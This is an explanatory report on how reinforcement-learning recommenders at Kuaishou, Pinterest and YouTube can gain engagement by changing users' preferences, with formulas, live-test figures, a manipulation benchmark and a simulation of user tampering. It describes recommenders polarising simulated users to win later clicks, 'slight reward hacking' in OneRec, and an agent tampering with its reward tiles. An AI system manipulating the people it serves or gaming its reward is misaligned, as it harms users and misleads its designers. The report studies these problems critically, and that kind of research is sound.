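# Preference manipulation by reinforcement-learning recommender systems: measurement, proposed remedies and why the problem is unsolved

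## How a recommender can gain by changing what its users want

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a catalogue too large to look through. Recommenders choose videos on YouTube, films on Netflix, songs on Spotify and posts in social media feeds. Most log what people click, watch and skip, and learn from this to predict what will hold their attention next. Some platforms, including YouTube and Facebook, have also used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over many steps.

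A recommender's reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. People's wants change over time, partly in response to what they see, and some wants are easier to serve than others. A system that collects reward over weeks or months may therefore get more reward by moving users towards wants that are easier to serve than by serving the wants they arrived with.

### The recommendation loop

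Engineers treat recommendation as a loop. The recommender holds information about the user, called the user state. It uses this state to choose a slate, the list of items shown on the screen. The user picks an item or ignores them all. The system records the engagement as its reward and updates the user state, and the loop starts again. The rule that turns a user state into a slate is called the policy, and training searches for a policy that yields high reward.

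The formal version is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making one choice after another under uncertainty. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, a paper largely from Google Research and YouTube, set it out for slates. R(s, A) is the engagement they expect when a user in state s sees slate A. P(s′ | s, A) is the probability that the user then moves to state s′. The value of following policy π from state s is

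V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states the user might move to. In words, the value is the engagement expected now plus the engagement expected later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how heavily the later part counts. Any effect of a slate on the person looking at it enters through P. The equation has no separate entry for a changed taste, which counts only for the future engagement it brings.

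The software's user state also leaves out much about the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a table of clicks by content category and time window (the last hour, the last six hours, the last day), which records what the user did but not why.

### Myopic and long-horizon training

If γ is 0, the second half of the equation disappears and the policy is myopic, meaning it maximises only the response to the next slate. A long-horizon policy, with γ close to 1, maximises the total over many future interactions.

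Ie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that practical recommenders were largely myopic, meaning that they optimised for immediate engagement. One good reason to change this is that, under a myopic policy, a click on a misleading headline counts as a success even if the reader leaves annoyed. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reducing clickbait was one of the original motives for optimising long-term metrics. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also criticises the focus on immediate engagement, and reports higher engagement and retention in live tests of a method that rewards signals from later in a user's activity.

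An invented example shows another possible effect of a longer horizon. At each of five steps, a recommender fills a one-item slate with either content A or content B. The user clicks A with probability 0.5 every time. They click B with probability 0.4 the first time they see it and 0.7 every time after that.

| What the policy shows | Expected clicks at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |
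| A once, then B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 3.0 |
| B every time | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 3.2 |

A myopic policy shows A because 0.5 is greater than 0.4. The user still hasn't seen B, so the policy makes the same choice at every later step and ends with 2.5 clicks. A long-horizon policy shows B from the start. It gets 0.1 fewer clicks than the myopic policy at the first step but 0.2 more at each of the other four, for a total of 0.4 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.2. Its only objective was to maximise clicks, and changing the user was the best way to do that.

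This can happen even over a short horizon. Over two steps, B already gets more clicks, 1.1 to 1.0. Over five steps with discounting, B has the higher total for any γ above roughly 0.34.

Myopia is also a weaker protection than the table suggests. If a friend sends the user some B, or the recommender shows B once at random to collect data, the click probability becomes 0.7 and the myopic policy will show B from then on. The policy had no incentive to cause the change, but it still benefits from it.

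The reward does not show whether the user is better off. If click probabilities are a fair measure of liking, five showings of B are worth 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 by the user's original tastes, less than the 2.5 from A, but 3.5 by the tastes the user ends up with. The arithmetic would be the same whether B was opera or gambling videos.

Ie and colleagues built a richer version of this trade-off into a simulation, where it appears as a benefit. Their simulated users have some level of interest in each of 20 topics, 14 of low average quality and 6 of high. Users choose from a slate of three documents based on interest, but their satisfaction afterwards depends on quality, and satisfying documents make the session last longer. Each document also shifts the user's interest in its topic up or down, more likely in the direction the user already leans. Random slates earned an average return of 159.2 per session,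 a myopic policy 166.3, and the best long-horizon policy 174.6.

Ie and colleagues describe the recommender's choice as "nudging a user's interests toward topics that tend to have higher quality" at some short-term loss. They credit the gain to better documents and longer sessions, but their comparison does not isolate how much came from changed interests. They designed their simulation so that engagement and quality rise together. If low-quality topics had kept users watching instead, the same training would have rewarded nudging users towards those topics.

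Real users' preferences plausibly differ in how much engagement they can yield. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a person with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than a person with mild tastes. Users whose next click is easy to guess may also engage more, because a recommender makes fewer mistakes with them.

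### Preferences are never observed

Here, a preference is what a user values or would choose. Platforms cannot log preferences, so they log choices and sometimes collect survey answers. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the gap with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on the next article, which is about federal politics.

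To get from choices back to preferences, researchers need a choice model, an assumed formula that links the two. A common one is the conditional logit. If u(j) is the hidden score that a user gives item j, the probability of choosing j from slate A is

P(j | A) = exp(τ·u(j)) / Σ exp(τ·u(i))

with the sum taken over every item i in the slate. The number τ describes how consistently the user goes for the higher score. Now take a user who picks one item over another 73% of the time. A score gap of 1 with τ = 1 produces that figure, and so does a gap of 0.5 with τ = 2. The clicks alone cannot tell a strong preference followed loosely from a weaker one followed closely. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes a broader version of the point with a game of chess: a machine that assumes players are perfectly rational, and watches one of them blunder, might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

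Surveys help, but survey answers are also behaviour, and the question can influence them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed them may make them more likely to say yes.

The feed also limits what behaviour there is to observe. In the model in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a system that underestimates a user's taste for a category rarely shows that category, so the user generates little behaviour that could correct the estimate. A temporary campaign that pushes the category can then raise engagement permanently, even if the user's taste stays the same, because it moves the system's estimate closer to what the user already liked.

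The example of A and B has the same ambiguity. The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 might reflect a new taste, or it might equally reflect new information, if the user did not know what B was, tried it, and found something they would have liked all along. The click log looks the same in both cases, but most people would judge them very differently.

### Influence, preference shift, incentive and manipulation

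Arguments about recommenders often fail to distinguish four things, the weakest of which is influence. Any feed, even one in random order, will have some effect on its users' mood, knowledge or behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, so evidence of influence does not on its own count against a system.

A preference shift is a change in a user's preferences over time, whatever its cause. People's tastes change because they grow older, make friends or hear a good argument. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should handle changing preferences, treats such change as natural. It identifies the concern as large or rapid shifts caused mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off.

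An incentive to change users is a property of the training setup, so it can exist before any user has changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour can increase the learner's performance, revealed if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually adopts it. In the example of A and B, the incentive to show B is present because showing B raises the five-step total, but it stays hidden from a myopic learner, which is not trained on that total. A long-horizon learner might also fail to pursue the incentive, for example because it has too little data on B.

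Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, test for what they call a control incentive using a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. The setup allows a control incentive over preferences if a path leads from the recommender's action through the user's preferences to the reward. Such a path exists whenever a recommender's slates affect users' tastes and its later reward depends on those tastes.

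Both papers caution that a recommender with no incentive to change its users' preferences differs from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. The latter would gain by shielding its users from good arguments and new evidence.

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define, and researchers disagree about which elements it requires. As a working definition, a recommender manipulates its users when its policy systematically changes what they want, without their knowledge and to their detriment, because the change raises its reward. An incentive to change people is not enough to count as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention an RL system that orders maths exercises to improve learning. Such a system needs an incentive to change what students believe in order to be useful.

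### Where the concern came from

An early paper on this problem, *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017), described the curation of a social network feed as an RL problem and argued that a capable enough algorithm could learn to manipulate users without the operator intending it. It compared this to a bar owner's free salted snacks, which sell drinks without the customers realizing why. It also cited a program that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. The paper included no experiments on recommenders and based its case on what RL had done in games.

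Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the idea to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that the solution for an algorithm that maximises clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not simply to present what users like. He suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, and he wrote as though the process were already under way and the resurgence of fascism were one of its consequences.

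Krueger and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its users. In a paper first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that polarises users to win later clicks, and they named this behaviour user tampering. Farquhar and colleagues proposed remedies in 2022, as did Carroll, Dragan and colleagues.

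Russell's stronger claim was that this was already happening. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, an April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but questioned whether existing ones did. Its argument was that changing people is difficult, so any gain from doing so would be hard to distinguish from noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. One reply pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with deep RL for its notifications, which would in theory create the incentive. This suggests that the incentive may have existed, but not that a system acted on it. A year later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

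The dispute leaves open whether this happens on real platforms and, if it did, whether anyone could prevent it. A simulation can help with the second question by showing whether a remedy works on users whose preferences the researcher specified in advance. Answering the first requires evidence from real people, whose preferences nobody can observe directly.

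## Reinforcement learning in live feeds: Kuaishou, YouTube and other platforms

Companies that run recommenders publish papers about them, mainly to show other engineers how a new method raised engagement. The papers describe rewards and training in enough detail to check whether a system has an incentive to change its users. It has this incentive only if some of the reward arrives late enough for users' preferences to have changed, and training credits that reward to the earlier recommendations that helped produce it.

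### OneRec at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has 400 million daily users across the main feeds of its app and a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. Its older recommender uses a series of separate models to retrieve candidate videos, narrow them down and rank them. OneRec, which the company described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), does all of this with one model built much like a language model.

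OneRec gives every video a code of three tokens, from coarse to fine, so that similar videos tend to have similar codes. The model takes in the user's age and gender, their last 20 videos, 256 videos they engaged with strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. It then generates the codes of videos to recommend, token by token, as a language model generates words.

In the first phase of training, the model learns to reproduce what the older recommender showed people, which limits it to being about as good as that recommender. Kuaishou's engineers added RL to get past this limit. For 1% of the users in the training stream, the model generates 512 videos, and a second neural network, the reward model, gives each one a "P-Score". The P is for preference, but the score is really a forecast of engagement: the network learned from logs to predict clicks, long views, likes and other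 responses, and to combine them into one number for each user. Training then makes a video more or less likely according to its advantage,

A(i) = (r(i) − m) / s

where r(i) is the P-Score of video i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group generated for that user. A video that scores above the group's average becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

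The formula has no term for what the user will watch later, not even the next video. Applied to the earlier choice between content A (click probability 0.5) and content B (0.4 at first, 0.7 later), it would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, ignoring B's later rise. In this report's terms, OneRec's RL is myopic. It meets neither condition for an incentive to change users, which considerably weakens the worry about one of the largest deployments of RL in a feed.

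Some of the worry remains, because OneRec trains continuously on live data and its recommendations will follow any change in its users. The engineers also choose between versions of the system using live tests, which they judge partly on a measure of activity over seven days. This amounts to a second, slower round of optimisation with a horizon of about a week. A version that happened to make people want more of what it showed would do better in the test, and the engineers would keep it without knowing why it did better.

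The live test of OneRec ran for one week on 5% of traffic. The generative model alone roughly matched the old system on time spent in the app, which rose 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite, but it drew fewer likes and follows. When the engineers also used the reward model to select among the generated videos, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. In a separate comparison of OneRec with and without RL on the P-Score, RL contributed 0.26% and 0.22%. The company has since extended OneRec to about a quarter of its requests.

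Kuaishou counts a 0.1% gain in time spent as statistically significant, which is 3.6 seconds for someone who spends an hour a day in the app. The sceptical 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that any gain from changing people's preferences would be hard to tell from noise, but with tests large enough to detect such small gains, engineers choosing between versions could select for them. They would not know whether a changed preference had produced the gain.

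An experiment with OneRec also shows that a system can increase its reward without achieving much of what its designers wanted. The engineers used predicted viewing as the only reward, and compared training on videos generated by the original pre-trained model with training on videos generated by the current model. Using the current model's videos raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the system had found videos for which the reward model predicted too much viewing. Exploiting such errors is probably easier than changing people's preferences.

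The engineers also noticed that OneRec, without extra filtering, showed more clips from viral content farms, which repackage other people's videos and vary in quality. They scaled down the P-Scores of such clips whenever their share passed a set limit. This cut exposure to them by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. A platform can therefore steer its recommender away from unwanted content with little loss of engagement, at least when it can label that content in advance.

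### Systems that count later rewards

Other systems do optimise over more than one response. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that engineers at Pinterest trained to maximise saves over a whole session. They trained it in a simulator made from an existing model that predicts how a user will respond to the next video. The simulated user can watch, save, hide or exit, and exiting ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.75, so a save ten videos later counts for about 6% of a save now.

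The live comparison, on 40 million users, nearly isolated the effect of the planning horizon. Both groups' recommenders optimized for saves, but one ranked videos by the immediate chance of a save and the other by the total number of saves expected over the session. The session-level policy produced 3.69% more saves and 15.81% more views of at least ten seconds.

RecoMind meets both conditions, but only within a session. Its simulator represents a user by a summary of their interests, which stays fixed during an episode, and a list of recent videos and responses. The policy therefore cannot learn to build a lasting taste in the user, though it can learn to exploit shorter effects, such as a run of videos that puts someone in the mood for more of the same.

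The simulator may also get those effects wrong. In the logs, people who have just watched cookery videos probably like cookery more than average. A model trained on those logs could predict that showing anyone a cookery video will make them more likely to watch the next one. A policy trained in the simulator would then be optimised to produce a change that does not happen in real users.

Another Kuaishou system fits the incentive most closely. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to maximise the total value of all future interactions between a user and a content creator. Their method, RLIV-UA, tracks each pair's clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts, which are payments viewers send to live streamers. Its action is a weight that moves the creator's content up or down in the user's ranking.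 For each kind of reward, it values an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the pair's next interaction, so a follow or a gift raises the value of the recommendations that led to it.

RLIV-UA discounts future rewards by the number of interactions between the pair, regardless of the time between them, so its horizon can extend over months. With a discount factor of 0.9, which worked best in simulation, a gift ten interactions from now counts for 35% of a gift today, whether those interactions take an afternoon or three months.

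Because of storage limits, Kuaishou could find a user-creator pair's previous interaction in its logs only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the pair's next state from its current state, the recommender's action and the user's response. The network is meant to fill gaps in the training data, but it also models how a user's relationship with a creator develops in response to recommendations.

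RLIV-UA therefore meets both conditions, and its stated goal is to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" between user and creator. Becoming attached to a streamer is a preference shift under the broad definition used here. Viewers may welcome this shift, since people enjoy finding creators they like. But the training rewards attachment to any creator who brings in later clicks, follows or gifts, and does not distinguish enjoyment of a creator from an expensive habit.

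In a test on live streams, revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), while the number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If the revenue came mainly from gifts, revenue per gift-giver rose by about 32%. Revenue does not measure whether viewers were glad to have spent the money.

In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues published *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, which describes a recommender for YouTube. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Engineers can define the reward for a recommendation as one click or as everything the user does afterwards, so knowing that a system uses REINFORCE is not enough to tell whether it has an incentive to manipulate preferences. Li and colleagues write that work like Chen's was not applied in a real environment with large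 numbers of users and items, but Ben Ayed and colleagues list it among successful online experiments.

In 2023 Qingpeng Cai and colleagues at Kuaishou described RLUR, a method that trains a recommender for retention, meaning whether users come back. Because return visits are rarer than clicks and come later, they added intermediate rewards to guide the learning. Li and colleagues later ran RLUR on simulated users modelled on Kuaishou's logs. Compared with an ordinary ranking model, it raised watch time per session from 59 to 151 but lowered the click rate from 0.59 to 0.45. All the RL methods in that comparison produced longer sessions and lower click rates. A longer horizon allows this trade-off, but the results do not show that the simulated users' tastes had changed.

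Retention has since moved into search. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, describe a Kuaishou system that decides how much weight each predicted response, such as a click or a long view, gets when ranking the results of one query. Part of its reward is a satisfaction score,

(1 − q) · [α · exp(−g/T) + (1 − α) · v]

where q is 1 if the user rephrases the query and 0 otherwise, g is the time until their next search relative to what is normal for them, and v is 1 if they return the next day. The constants α and T set the balance between the two signals of return and how fast the score falls as the gap grows.

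SaFRO makes one decision per query, but some of its reward depends on what happens a day later. A system rewarded in this way would gain if a page of results made someone more inclined to open the app the next day. How long after the recommendation the reward can arrive therefore matters more than the number of steps, which would put SaFRO in the same class as OneRec. The query restrains SaFRO, because users have said what they want and can see when the results ignore it.

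The incentive also exists without RL. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* presents its method as a practical substitute for RL at Pinterest. Ordinary prediction models learn which items tend to precede saves and downloads later in the session, and the platform ranks those items higher. One of the rewards favours items that a user engages with and that are unlike all their established interests. Pinterest wants this to help people find new uses for the site, so it is deliberately trying to widen what they look for.

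### What the live tests measure

| System | Latest reward that counts | Live test | Reported gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec with reward-model selection | Predicted response to one video | 5% of traffic, one week | Time in app +0.54% (Kuaishou), +1.24% (Lite) |
| RecoMind | End of the session | 40 million users | Videos watched +8.85%, saves +3.69% |
| RLIV-UA, live streams | Later interactions with the same creator | 20% of users, July–October 2024 | Revenue +38.64%, new followers +8.28% |
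| RLIV-UA, short videos | Later interactions with the same creator | 20% of users, November–December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest's reward for deeper sessions | End of the session | 1.5% of traffic, 3–4 weeks | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, time in app +0.10% |

All the gains in the table are changes in behaviour, which the papers often call satisfaction. Li and colleagues define user satisfaction as session length, watch time and click rate, and Zhou and colleagues infer it from rephrased queries and return visits. None of the figures comes from asking users what they thought or checking whether their preferences had changed by the end of the test.

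These are A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old system or the new one, so they are good evidence that the new system caused the gain. They cannot show how it did so. Write E(π, p) for the engagement that policy π gets from users with preferences p. Both groups start with preferences p₀. Suppose that by the end the old policy has left its users as they were, while the new one has moved its users to p₁. The difference in engagement is then

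E(new, p₁) − E(old, p₀) = [E(new, p₀) − E(old, p₀)] + [E(new, p₁) − E(new, p₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from serving people's original tastes better, and the second is the gain from changing those tastes. The test measures only their sum. In the example of A and B, the long-horizon policy loses 0.5 clicks through worse matching and gains 1.2 by changing the user, for a sum of 0.7.

Researchers cannot compute either bracket from the test, because E(new, p₀) describes the new system serving users it had not changed, which did not happen. To learn about the second bracket, they would need a further step, such as returning both groups to the same recommender afterwards and looking for differences that persist.

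The length of a test matters too. If people's tastes take months to change, a one-week gain probably comes mostly from better matching, and the test will miss any later effect the system has on them. For example, when Pinterest began to penalise items that users opened and left within a second, the first results on the home feed looked good, but longer measurement found falling retention and engagement among less frequent users. The engineers set a shorter cut-off for those users and got better results in a month-long test. They found the problem because it eventually reduced engagement. A change in what people want might never show up as a problem in engagement data, because it could raise engagement for as long as it lasted.

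### A benchmark that starts from known tastes

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tried to separate the two explanations by building a test in which the original tastes are known. Their framework, Mirror, tests recommenders on simulated users in four stages. First, the researchers show each user every item alone, before any recommender has acted, and record the probability of a click as the user's initial preference. Second, they collect training data with simple recommenders, including one that ranks items purely by initial preference and one that ranks them purely to maximise clicks, and mix the data from these two in different proportions. Third, they train the algorithms under study on this data and run them on the same users. Fourth, they compare users' clicks with their initial preferences.

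They propose two measures. Preference Shift follows how far users' tastes move over repeated rounds of recommendation. The Manipulation Score concerns a single list, and combines its click rate C with F, the share of clicks that go to the user's initial favourites. It compares the recommended list (subscript D) with the same items in an unbiased order (subscript U), meaning one in which the items the user was initially most likely to click come first:

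Score = exp( max[(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0] + max[(C_D − C_U)/(C_D + C_U), 0] )

The lowest possible score is 1, which means that the list got no extra clicks and drew no clicks away from favourites.

In an invented example, the unbiased order of a ten-item list gets a click rate of 0.2, with 60% of clicks on favourites, and the recommended order gets 0.3, with 40%. Each term in the exponent is 0.2, so the score is exp(0.4), or about 1.49. The user clicks on 1.2 favourites in both cases, and the recommended order only adds one click on something else. The score does not distinguish between an extra click that was a trick and one that was a pleasant surprise. Because the formula adds its two terms separately, a list that raised both the click rate and the share of favourites could also score above 1. The score can be interpreted only alongside the click rate and the share of clicks on favourites.

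Zhu and colleagues ran the benchmark in four simulated settings, two with hand-written rules for user behaviour and two with behaviour learned from data. A higher click rate did not necessarily mean that an algorithm had identified users' initial tastes better. Algorithms that rearrange a whole list, taking account of how items affect each other, got more clicks than algorithms that score each item separately, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. One of their methods was to place an item after similar but worse ones, which made it look better by comparison. Because the effect takes place within one list, even a myopic recommender can gain clicks this way. When recommendations ran over several rounds, algorithms that used recent behaviour changed users' preferences more.

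Algorithms also became more manipulative when trained on more manipulative recommendations, and the more powerful models were more sensitive to this. If the same holds outside the simulation, systems such as OneRec, which begin by learning from what an older recommender showed, could inherit that recommender's tendency to change users, even if their own reward were entirely myopic.

The benchmark's definition of manipulation is very broad. Zhu and colleagues count a user as manipulated whenever the user's preferences change during use and the change brings the platform more clicks or revenue, whether or not the user is worse off. Under this definition, someone who discovers a love of jazz through a music app and listens to it for years has been manipulated. Zhu and colleagues also assume that behaviour truly reflects preference at the moment of choice, which sets aside the problem that the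 motive behind a choice can't be seen.

The simulation's results depend on how the simulated users respond, and on a first stage that no platform could carry out. A real catalogue is too large to show anyone item by item, and seeing the items would affect the person's tastes. Most people whose preferences a platform might want to measure have also been using its recommender for years.

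## Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation of user tampering

Like Zhu and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans worked with simulated users whose original tastes they knew. In their small simulation of political news, a recommender learned to polarise users because this increased their later clicks. They also used a causal diagram to argue that the same danger exists in almost any media recommender trained by RL, and that known remedies for similar problems would not remove it.

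### The path from a recommendation to a later click

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a Markov decision process whose state contains only what the platform has recorded. The state doesn't include the user's opinions, so they add these to the diagram as a separate variable, θ.

One arrow runs from each recommendation to the user's opinions at the next step, because people's views respond to what they read. Another runs from the user's opinions to the next state, because users with identical records, like Alice and Bob, can respond differently to the same article. Together the arrows form a path:

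A(t) → θ(t+1) → S(t+2) → R(t+1)

Here A(t) is the recommendation at step t, θ(t+1) is the user's opinions afterwards, S(t+2) is the record after the user has responded to the next recommendation, and R(t+1) is the reward for that response. Longer versions of the path lead to rewards many steps later. A recommender can also earn clicks by serving people's existing tastes, through the shorter path A(t) → S(t+1) → R(t), but only the path through θ can reward it for changing those tastes.

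Kasirzadeh and Evans call the exploitation of this path "user tampering", and it can also occur outside politics. In one of their examples, a drinks company's adverts show people playing basketball. A recommender learns to show users basketball posts before the adverts, because users who have become interested in the sport are more likely to engage with them.

They conclude from the path that the recommender has an incentive to tamper, but the path alone does not show this. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of diagram and point out that it can rule out such an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The diagram would look the same if recommendations barely changed people's opinions, or changed them in ways that brought no extra clicks. The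 incentive depends on the size of these effects, which Evans and Kasirzadeh chose for their simulation.

### The simulated users

Each episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user. Every recommendation is a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post, and a click earns the recommender a reward of 1. Three probabilities, one for each kind of post, describe how likely the user is to click.

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post | Own-side probability after 8 opposing posts |
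|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | no change |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a factor p, which varies between 1.01 and 1.10 and averages 1.055. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75, a limit they call arbitrary, so that no user would end up clicking on everything. They do not report the users' final probabilities, so the last column of the table is calculated from their rule by applying the average factor to eight opposing posts.

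Nothing else changes users, including centrist posts and posts from their own side. An opposing post has its full effect even if the user ignores it, and left-wing users ignore nine out of ten right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They describe their version as a significant simplification.

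### What the recommender learned

The recommender used Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from making recommendation a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After every response it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the three possible next recommendations, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Because the update includes this maximum, the value of showing right-wing posts rises if they lead to states in which the user clicks more, even though they draw few clicks themselves. With γ at 0.999, a click on the last post counts for 97% as much as a click on the first.

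The state consists of six counts: how many posts of each kind the user has seen, and how many of each kind they have clicked on. These counts have nearly two million possible combinations, and the state does not include the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning instead of the neural networks that platforms use because it provably converges to the best policy. The proof requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action. The six counts meet this condition while the user's tastes stay fixed. Once tastes change, the order of past posts also matters, and the counts do not record it, so the learned policy may not be the best one.

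For each training episode, Kasirzadeh and Evans picked one of the five users at random. They do not report the number of training episodes. After training, they ran the policy for 10,000 episodes with each user.

The recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, and their responses revealed which way they leaned. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half, by which time they were more likely to click on left-wing posts. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom no post could change, got a mixture roughly in proportion to their initial tastes.

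The recommender switched with about 15 posts remaining, close to the point where further polarisation would no longer have increased total clicks. For the strong-left user, replacing a left-wing post with a right-wing one initially loses an expected 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks. It also raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing post by an average of 0.055 × 0.4 = 0.022, so 14 of those posts make up the loss. Once the user's probability of clicking on a left-wing post has reached 0.61, another right-wing post loses about 0.5 clicks, which takes about 15 left-wing posts to make up.

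The gain from tampering is small. After the recommender has used seven posts to find out the user's leaning, showing a strong-left user eight right-wing posts and fifteen left-wing ones would yield about 10.0 clicks, compared with 9.2 for 23 left-wing posts at the original click probability.

The result also depends heavily on p. Over 30 posts, showing even one opposing post reduces total clicks unless it raises the strong-left user's click probability by at least 2.6%, and the average rise in the simulation is about twice that. Over 300 posts, a rise of 0.25% would be enough if it lasted. An effect that small would be hard to detect in real people, but a recommender with a long enough horizon could still gain clicks from it.

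Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple baseline, which recommends posts at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to whichever kind has the best click rate so far. The baseline is safer and earned similar rewards, so they find it worrying that training converged on tampering every time they repeated it.

The baseline also influences users, though. Its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, enough to raise the strong-left user's probability from 0.40 to about 0.48. A cleaner test would train the same algorithm on users with fixed tastes, run the resulting policy on users whose tastes can change, and compare the clicks it gets with those the tampering policy gets.

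The recommender followed the same three phases with four users who were not part of its training, including an "extremely left" user with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. This is limited evidence that its strategy generalises, since the new users had different starting tastes but changed according to the same rule as the training users.

### Do remedies for reward tampering carry over?

An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward, instead of doing the task. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but it can also step on tiles that change which objects earn points. A standard RL agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds earn points, and collects both.

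Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies for this problem do not transfer well to recommenders. In their diagram, the user's opinions affect what the user does next, and they believe no practical redesign of the state could easily remove that link. Everitt and colleagues, however, mention social media algorithms that influence users' emotions to get more likes as a possible existing case of reward tampering. Whether Everitt and colleagues' remedies carry over to recommenders depends on what each one requires.

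One remedy is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. This does not help with a recommender rewarded for clicks, because its reward function remains one point per click when the user changes, and a polarised user clicks more. If the user's opinions are treated as the reward function instead, the remedy fails because Everitt and colleagues' guarantee requires that changing the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, whereas a user's opinions affect what they click on. Kasirzadeh and Evans are right about this remedy as it stands.

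Designers could change what earns the reward. For example, each post could earn the probability that the user would have clicked it at the start of the episode. Left-wing posts would then always earn 0.4 from the strong-left user and right-wing posts 0.1, so polarising the user would only reduce the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proposes a related design that rewards the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives also exclude any reward gained by changing the user's opinions.

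*Discovering Agents* (2022) casts doubt on the predicted-clicks design because the design's safety depends on where the user model came from. For example, if engineers fitted the model to clicks from people whom earlier recommendations had influenced, its predictions could reflect that influence, and a policy trained on those predictions could still learn to exploit it.

Another of Everitt and colleagues' remedies treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's behaviour as evidence about it. Because the reward function is fixed, the agent cannot tamper with it. But recommendations do affect tastes, so designers would have to choose a fixed target, such as the user's tastes on joining the platform, and infer those tastes from clicks made after hundreds of recommendations. To do this, they would have to assume a formula for how recommendations change behaviour, which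 they could not check because they never observe the original tastes.

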